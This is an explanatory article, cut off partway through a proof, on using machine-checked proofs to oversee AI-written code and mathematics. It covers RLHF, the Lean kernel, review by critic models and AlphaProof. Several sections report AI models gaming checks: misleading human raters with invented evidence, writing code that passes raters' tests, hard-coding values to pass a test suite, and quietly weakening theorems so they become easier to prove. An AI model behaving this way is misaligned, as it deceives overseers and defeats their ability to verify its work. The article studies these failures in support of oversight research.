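# Formal verification of AI-written code and reasoning when people cannot check the output

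## What it means to check a proof instead of reading an answer

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that a program or an argument satisfies an exactly stated claim. For decades, people used it for only a few programs whose failure would be very damaging, such as an operating-system kernel or a compiler, because specialists needed years to write the proofs. Researchers and companies have recently begun using it to check the programs and deductions that language models write.

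A model can generate five thousand lines of code in a few minutes, and a programmer then has to decide whether to rely on them. Reading the code is slow and misses errors. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, survived two years of code review (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*), even though people wrote that code at human speed. Many developers have stopped reading the code altogether. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes programmers becoming supervisors of code they once would have written, and often just its consumers. Readers of a long mathematical deduction are in the same position, except that they cannot test it by running it.

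### How approval becomes a training signal

Human judgement of this kind matters before a model reaches any user, because developers train models on it. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and marked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict those choices, on the assumption that

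P(person prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If A leads by two points, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 88 per cent. The agent was trained to maximize this predicted score.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

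No step in this chain measures whether a program is correct; the data record only which program a rater preferred. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten. Random mistakes do little harm across many comparisons because they favour no particular kind of answer. But if raters regularly prefer a wrong program with neat comments and a confident explanation to a correct but clumsy-looking one, the reward model will learn to give higher scores for neatness and confidence, and training will push the language model towards both. In experiments, raters have approved wrong answers that looked right. Oversight through feedback is therefore only about as good as the raters' judgement, which is weakest on long technical work.

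### Statement, proof and kernel

Formal verification changes what the person has to judge. It begins with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A specification is one kind of formal statement, which is a claim, such as a theorem or a legal rule, written in a formal language. A proof is a chain of steps from axioms and definitions to the statement, with each step justified by a fixed rule of logic. People or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks the proofs mechanically. Isabelle and Rocq are long-established examples. Most recent work with language models uses Lean, which is also a programming language, so a program, its specification and its proof can be in one file.

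Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT:

```lean
theorem and_swap_term (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The third line is the proof, which joins the right half of h and the left half, in that order.

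The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a label for what kind of object something is, and a proof as an object with that label. The kernel works out the label of the third line from its parts. Since h proves "p and q", h.right proves q and h.left proves p, and And.intro joins a proof of q and a proof of p into a proof of "q and p". The kernel then compares this result with the statement in the theorem and accepts the proof because they match. If the third line had joined the halves in the other order, the kernel would have computed "p and q", found a mismatch and rejected the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to build their own checker, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a proof is accepted. The kernel makes the same kind of comparison for a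 proof of fifty thousand lines, but it takes longer.

People seldom write proof objects by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof and assemble it, or they ask a language model. A faulty tactic can fail to produce a proof, but it cannot make a bad one pass, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of where it came from. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count, and other programmers have written independent checkers in other languages for the same proofs.

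A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In Lean, this means never accepting a proof of False, a statement in the library from which every other statement follows. A checker that accepted a proof of False would accept a proof of anything. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the logic, the kernel's code, and the hardware and operating system that run it, but not the language model that found the proof. If the guarantee must hold for a running program and not only for its source text, the trusted base also includes the compiler.

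### Why checking is mechanical and finding is not

A given proof has finitely many steps, and the kernel needs no insight to check them. Finding a proof is harder, because no general procedure can determine whether one exists. The mathematician David Hilbert, who proposed in 1921 to put all of mathematics on a formal footing, wanted such a procedure, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in the 1930s that it is impossible. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, retells this history. A computer could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. If the statement has a proof, the search will eventually reach it. Otherwise the search will run for ever, and while it is running an observer cannot tell whether it will end. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) notes that most of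 the interesting questions about software's behaviour also have no general algorithm when the software can use unlimited memory.

For most of the field's history, people had to find the proofs themselves. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and took around 165,000 lines of proof, roughly nineteen for each line of code. Donaldson, who left formal verification for software testing a decade ago because verification would not scale, now regards a language model as an endless but fallible source of candidate proofs. Its errors use up time and computing power, but the proof checker's kernel rejects the bad candidates. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. That is one person's experience, and the agent had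 the earlier proof to adapt, but it shows why an argument that was mostly theoretical in 2020 has become practical.

Proof also differs from testing, the usual way of checking software. A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Testers therefore try a sample and hope it includes the inputs that trigger errors. Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none.

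Reasoning about an arbitrary input lets a proof cover every input without testing each one. Freer and Subramanian give an example from cryptography, the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by comparing each of its bits with the matching bit of a key and writing 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The claim is that encrypting the result again with the same key returns the original message. The Lean proof considers an arbitrary position in a message of arbitrary length. The message bit and the key bit at that position are each 0 or 1, so there are four cases, and direct calculation confirms the claim in each. Because the position and length are arbitrary, these four calculations prove the claim for every message.

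### A sorting function that sorts nothing

The guarantee extends to everything the statement covers and to nothing else. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it with the requirement that the output be in order. This Lean code meets the requirement:

```lean
def sort (input : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem sort_in_order (input : List Nat) :
    (sort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
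```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem is that, for every input, no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. An empty list contains no numbers that could be out of order, so the theorem is true and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though the program is useless.

The remedy is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Given the list 3, 1, the function above returns an empty list, which is not a rearrangement of 3, 1. The program doesn't meet both requirements, so no proof that it does can exist, and a sound checker will reject any attempted proof from a model. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in the input and output would be too weak, because a program could drop repeats and turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A rearrangement must keep the count of each number.

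For lists of whole numbers, any two programs that meet both requirements return the same output for the same input. The requirements don't limit running time, though, so if speed matters, the specification has to include it. A program that tried every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one would meet both requirements, and a list of twenty different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

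### Older roots

The idea of using a small checker for untrusted work is much older than language models. In 1967, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built Automath, a formal language for mathematics with a proof checker. A proof assistant meets what is now called the de Bruijn criterion if it expresses every finished proof in a simple core language, so that a sceptic can ignore how the proof was found and rely only on a small checker. Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s also limited how much code had to be trusted, but did so differently. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that in LCF-style systems, code can obtain a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, one for each rule of inference.

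*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) applied the asymmetry between producing and checking to ordinary computation. A program checker tests whether a program's answer on one input is correct, without showing that the program is correct on other inputs. Each time a sorting program ran, its checker would test the two conditions above, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. In the late 1990s, George Necula's work on proof-carrying code addressed software from unknown sources. The producer ships a program with a proof that it obeys a published safety policy, for instance that it never reads memory outside its own area. The recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer. Formal verification of AI-written code uses a very similar arrangement, with a language model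 as the producer.

### The machine checks the answer, people check the question

Miranda's short essay *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026) presents formal verification as a form of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working when a system produces more, or harder, material than people can inspect. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem can be stated in one sentence, but its proof takes hundreds of pages and very few people can follow it. If a model supplied the proof in Lean, the kernel would check it, and a person would only have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

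People still need to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. The kernel would accept a file that proved Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself could prove. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, presumably because the proof leads people to trust the statement more than they would a bare assertion.

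De Moura, who is the principal designer of Lean and so has an interest in the outcome, argued in February 2026 that software tests fail against a capable code generator, because it can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests and little more. He cites a C compiler that AI agents wrote for Anthropic, which by his account contains hard-coded values added to pass its test suite. He writes that a proof cannot be gamed in this way. He is right if the statement being proved is fixed, but people have to keep control of that statement. The program that returns an empty list meets its specification without doing the intended job, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that models sometimes weaken a theorem without notice to make it easier to prove.

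It also needs the statement to be easier to judge than the thing it describes, and specialists disagree about this. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts 5,000 lines of generated code with a 25-line specification, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The computer scientist Anthony Hall argued in 1990 that any practising engineer can learn the mathematics of specification. Donaldson has found it harder than that. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, supports him. Test vectors and human review of the specifications found defects that the proofs had missed, including one in an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, which the paper attributes to the lack of a machine-readable version of the standard. De Moura's partial solution is to use a slow, obviously correct program as the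 specification and require the model to prove that its fast version always gives the same result. This should work well for sorting or data compression. It is less clear what the slow and obvious version of a hospital's triage software would be, and he grants that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values, which leaves open who decides what "correct" means.

What an accepted proof is worth in a particular case therefore depends on three questions.

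**Is the checker sound?** The checker's kernel is a program and can have faults, and a model under pressure to produce proofs may find them. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones in its advice on which checks to run.

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. If a condition is missing or a definition is subtly wrong, a valid proof can establish a different theorem from the one intended.

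A specification can be accurate in every line and still omit the property that safety depends on. De Moura gives the example of a library that encrypts internet traffic. A proof could show that the library's output is correct for every input without revealing that its running time varies slightly with the secret key. An attacker who can measure that time precisely can then work out the key.

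## Human raters who approved wrong answers

A false acceptance is a rater's approval of a wrong output. In an often-cited study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the rate of false acceptance. They asked people to judge the output of language models from before and after this training, and compared the verdicts with answers known to be correct. After training, the false acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points higher on reading questions and 18 points higher on programming problems, though the models had hardly improved at either task. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the training for the reading questions.

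### Two tasks, before and after training

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. A rater with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which option was right. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program. A rater then had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every APPS test for its problem.

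For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. All had passed a trial round in which the researchers dismissed careless candidates and those who simply agreed with the model. They earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

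Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers ran the training twice with different reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. There was no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so the researchers instead rewarded a program during training if it passed the two easiest APPS tests. They chose two because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

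| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false-acceptance figures compare the two versions of the model only on questions that both got wrong. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes. With only ten raters, the programming result is only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049). On the reading task, raters' verdicts were wrong 42.9 per cent of the time before training with the task-specific reward model and 58.5 per cent afterwards, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

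### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers. One argument defended the first option at the start and the second at the end, and the rater noticed. After training, each argument defended one answer throughout. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained version made up a passage of economic statistics, with named researchers and dollar amounts, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

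Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but the trained version's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, which the model had never seen. In one case the trained version's program misled the rater and the earlier version's did not, although the trained version's passed only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3 per cent. The trained version also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more nested loops, so raters relied on their tests instead of following the logic. It was less likely to include lines that might read past the end of a list, an error raters often looked for first.

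Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify bad programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment.

### How approval rewards the errors that raters miss

Some invented numbers show what a developer would see. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. Raters accept 80 per cent of the right answers (400) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (200). Approval is 60 per cent, and a third of the approved answers are wrong. After training, the model still gets 500 right, but raters now accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers (300). Approval has risen to 70 per cent, and 43 per cent of the approved answers are wrong. In general, if a is the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that raters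 accept and f the share of wrong ones,

wrong share of approved answers = (1 − a)f / (at + (1 − a)f)

A higher approval rate does not by itself show that the answers improved. If accuracy had risen from 50 to 75 per cent and raters had kept accepting 40 per cent of wrong answers, approval would also have reached 70 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the approved answers would have been wrong.

False acceptance can rise even if raters are as careful as before. Suppose raters accept 20 per cent of obviously wrong answers and 70 per cent of subtly wrong ones. If 60 per cent of the wrong answers are obvious, overall false acceptance is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes an output more frequent if it scores better than the model's other attempts at the same question. On a question that the model never answers correctly, subtle errors score better than average and obvious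 ones worse, so subtle errors become more common. Once they make up 80 per cent of the wrong answers, false acceptance is 60 per cent.

When the model can answer a question, right answers score highest, at 80 per cent, so training favours them over both kinds of error. Training therefore pushes the model towards subtle errors most strongly when it lacks the ability or the information to be right. Raters do less damage when they reject right answers than when they approve wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that wrongly rejecting a success mainly slows learning, while wrongly accepting a failure reinforces the wrong behaviour.

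In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct answers instead of rewards that imitated human approval. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the original rewards. Since both experiments used reinforcement learning, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger increase in false acceptance.

### Faults in the training set-up

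The main challenge comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but their retrained reading model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. They found in the code that the training program had cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model had never received the passage. The model in training usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the model in training could raise its score mainly by being persuasive.

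Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading set-ups with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it stayed around 50. They then went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward model's score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the new model or instructions must also have mattered. They did not repeat the human study.

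Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They write that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates a rater with no time to check a long source. The argument about raters is partly convincing, since real raters often approve summaries of documents they haven't read. But the original paper presented its procedure as standard practice and, according to the critics, didn't mention that inputs were shortened or that the passage was withheld. The rise of 24 points is best read as the result of training when neither the model nor the judge can tell what is true, and it may be a poor guide to the effects of well-run training.

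The programming result is more robust. The training program cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The figures from before training don't depend on the faulty reward. Even then, people with three minutes and the whole passage in front of them accepted more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

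Later studies support parts of the 2024 experiment's findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. The share of answers that the evaluator rated perfect rose to more than 80 per cent, while empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more frequent. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68 per cent of judgements. They had to say which model was right, which may have encouraged them to choose one even when all were wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) observed evaluators over three rounds and found that they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment's distinctive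 comparison, which measured human raters' error rates against known answers before and after training.

### Why people miss errors

A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which take about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part or trust the model's argument. More time helps, but reviewers can still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), contractors reviewed short pieces of Python containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece and still found far fewer of the bugs than a language model did.

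The contractors also lacked knowledge of particular libraries that some tasks required, though they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues put this lack of expertise second among the reasons for the gap, after the brevity of the contractors' reviews and ahead of the difficulty of the bugs themselves. A developer can hire specialists, but few are available for the hardest material.

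Even reviewers with the skill and willingness to check code carefully may not have time to check all of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI, measured by completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company reached the target after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than people did, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so there was no sign that more bugs were getting through, although those rates count only bugs that somebody has noticed.

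In other cases, no person reviews the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Some errors are hard to see because no single line contains them. One function might return a distance in metres while another, a thousand lines away, expects kilometres. Each function looks correct by itself. An error in a single step can also be missed when the deduction is long. If one of 200 steps is false, a reader who checks ten at random has a one in twenty chance of finding it.

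Readers used to be able to save effort by judging the writing, because a confused paper gave them good reason to suspect the mathematics and a clear one gave them some reason to trust it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a Fields medallist, told Live Science for its article *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians also used to be terrible mathematical writers who emphasized the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Language models write well whether or not they are right. They can also get wrong answers past raters without polish. In the programming experiment, the trained model's code became harder to read, but the raters relied on a few easy tests, and the model learned to pass those.

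### Review by another model

An alternative to proof is to have a second model look for errors that people miss. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The critic was then trained on these rankings with reinforcement learning. The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for in each critique. Without them, a contractor might prefer a critique for its style and not notice that it had missed a serious bug.

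Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. When a second person re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they lowered the rating substantially in 6 per cent of cases.

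The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims. The test programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not examine bugs spread over many lines. They warned that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could harm a model trained on the resulting labels.

OpenAI's later code reviewer is a working product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that can search the whole code base and run programs, where earlier tools saw only the changed lines. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every one inside it. Because developers ignore a noisy tool, OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer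 false alarms. A comment is worth posting if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes twenty more. The reviewer should then post only comments with more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being correct, and keep its weaker suspicions to itself. Under such a rule, a review with no comments doesn't mean that the reviewer found nothing suspicious.

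The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on code written by people. These percentages measure usefulness only roughly, because an ignored comment may still have been correct. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. OpenAI suggests that model-written code may be harder to verify. The test included only confirmed bugs, so it could not measure how many others the reviewer misses.

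People still have to judge the comments. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was correct. She also said colleagues had started to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release.

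Outside tests give very different detection rates, partly because they use different models and count different things as a defect. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that several agents, including Codex and Claude Code, raised about 40 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest systems tested detected about a third of known defects. The highest figures come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), whose test set has 1,800 tasks. In its first five comments, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those that people found only after merging. The bugs found after merging are the better test because human review had missed them. The agents spent most of their time reading code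 and seldom ran it, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description of what a change did.

False alarms remain common too. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that for 12 of 13 review agents used on real projects, less than 60 per cent of the feedback was useful on average. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models reported errors in correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse.

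### When writer and reviewer share the same errors

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of bugs, independently of each other, only 4 per cent will get past both, but if they miss the same bugs, the second review adds nothing. Likewise, if a model misreads a requirement and writes code to match, a reviewer inclined to the same misreading will find nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this problem is inherent in review without an outside specification, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself.

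There is good evidence that models' errors overlap. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one collection of mostly multiple-choice tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On four-option questions, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors* also found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors overlap more as models become more capable. If this trend continues, models that review work will share more errors with the model that wrote it, just as those errors become harder for people to spot.

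Models that review code can also favor their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own patches (small changes meant to fix reported bugs) as more correct than identical patches attributed to another model. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to write code with flaws that its own review won't catch. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on people's. So far the two rates have stayed close.

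Using a different model as reviewer helps to some extent. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its records of the same-model reviews have gaps.

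*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (June 2026) found another weakness in reviewers of long reasoning by giving reasoning models solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the faulty step or made up a justification for it. The paper reports that this behaviour disappeared when the final answer was wrong. Such a reviewer is least useful for a new theorem, where everyone may expect the conclusion to be true and the open question is whether the argument proves it.

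Another approach is to make the model's output easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps one model's solution fixed and trains a second model to translate it into a form that a verifier can follow, so that making the solution clearer doesn't make it less accurate. The results are promising, but nobody has yet measured whether people check the translations better than the original solutions.

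### What a reviewer catches and what a proof rules out

A model reviewer can work without a specification. It can read a request in ordinary English, notice that a program handles refunds but ignores partial refunds, and ask whether this was intended. It can also object to the specification itself. The kernel accepts the proof that the output is in order for the sorting function that always returns an empty list, but a competent reviewer would point out that the function is useless. A reviewer can also supply an input on which a program fails, which is more helpful than a failed proof attempt, because the prover can fail to find a proof even when the program is correct.

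By contrast, a formal proof covers inputs that neither the writer nor the reviewer thought of, and the proof checker's kernel rejects a faulty step however fluent the prose around it is. The kernel is not trained on data, so it does not share the writer's blind spots. Tao told Live Science that requiring AI to write its output in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs.

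The difference matters most in training. Training a model on another model's approval creates the same pressure as training it on people's approval, because both reward errors that the reviewer misses. With a sound kernel as the judge, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the false acceptance rate f is zero. By the formula above, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is then also zero at any accuracy above zero, if "wrong" means failing to prove the formal statement.

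## AlphaProof: a proof checker in place of the human rater during training

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write mathematical proofs in Lean, using the kernel's accept-or-reject result as the reward. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. Other provers had done better at the same competition by then, but AlphaProof is still a clear example of a model that learned from a proof checker instead of from people's approval.

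### The training loop

Training needed far more Lean problems than people had written. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the team trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the resulting collection has 80 million formal problems, about eighty for each original.

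A second network, the prover, proposes the steps of a proof. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post drawing on a talk by project co-leader Thomas Hubert, reports that this network first learned the usual proof steps from Lean's main library. DeepMind then trained it with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In AlphaProof, a move is a proof step, and the system wins when Lean accepts the finished proof.

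At each point the network suggests several steps, and a search program explores the promising ones. Some steps split a goal into parts that all need proofs. A proof by induction, for example, requires proving a first case and a step from each case to the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search rates such a split by its hardest part. Suppose the network scores goals from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (as good as proved). A step that leaves two goals with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 then rates 0.2, which ranks it below a step that leaves one goal with a score of 0.5.

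AlphaProof tries to both prove and disprove each statement. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, training makes the network more likely to choose similar steps, which lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems for several weeks before the competition.

A problem that the prover never solves gives it no reward to learn from. A few thousand attempts will usually produce some proofs if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but almost certainly none if one in a billion does. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them during the contest until it could prove the original. Lemmata notes that this extra training adapted the network to that one problem only.

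### One olympiad problem, from question to proof

Problem 2 in 2024 asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for every n from some point on. If a is 1 and b is 2, the numbers are 3 and 2ⁿ + 1. Their greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1, so this pair fails. The pair where a and b are both 1 works because both numbers are always 2.

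DeepMind's staff wrote the question in Lean with a gap for the answer. Gemini then suggested answers, on the order of a hundred per problem according to Hubert's slides, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. The calculation above, for example, disproves any answer that includes the pair 1 and 2. The only correct pair is 1 and 1.

A variation for the extra training might fix b at 1, so that the numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, dividing aⁿ + 1 by a + 1 leaves the same remainder as dividing 2 by it, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. The greatest common divisor can eventually stay constant only if a + 1 is at most 2, so a must be 1. A verified proof of this easier claim would make the network more likely to try dividing by a + 1, which is a special case of the idea that solves the whole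 problem.

The proof uses remainders after division by ab + 1. Neither a nor b shares a factor greater than 1 with ab + 1, so by Euler's theorem there is a positive exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1. The same is true of every positive multiple of k.

1. Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, namely 0. Since a shares no factor with ab + 1, it follows that ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. By the same argument it divides bⁿ + a, so it divides their greatest common divisor.
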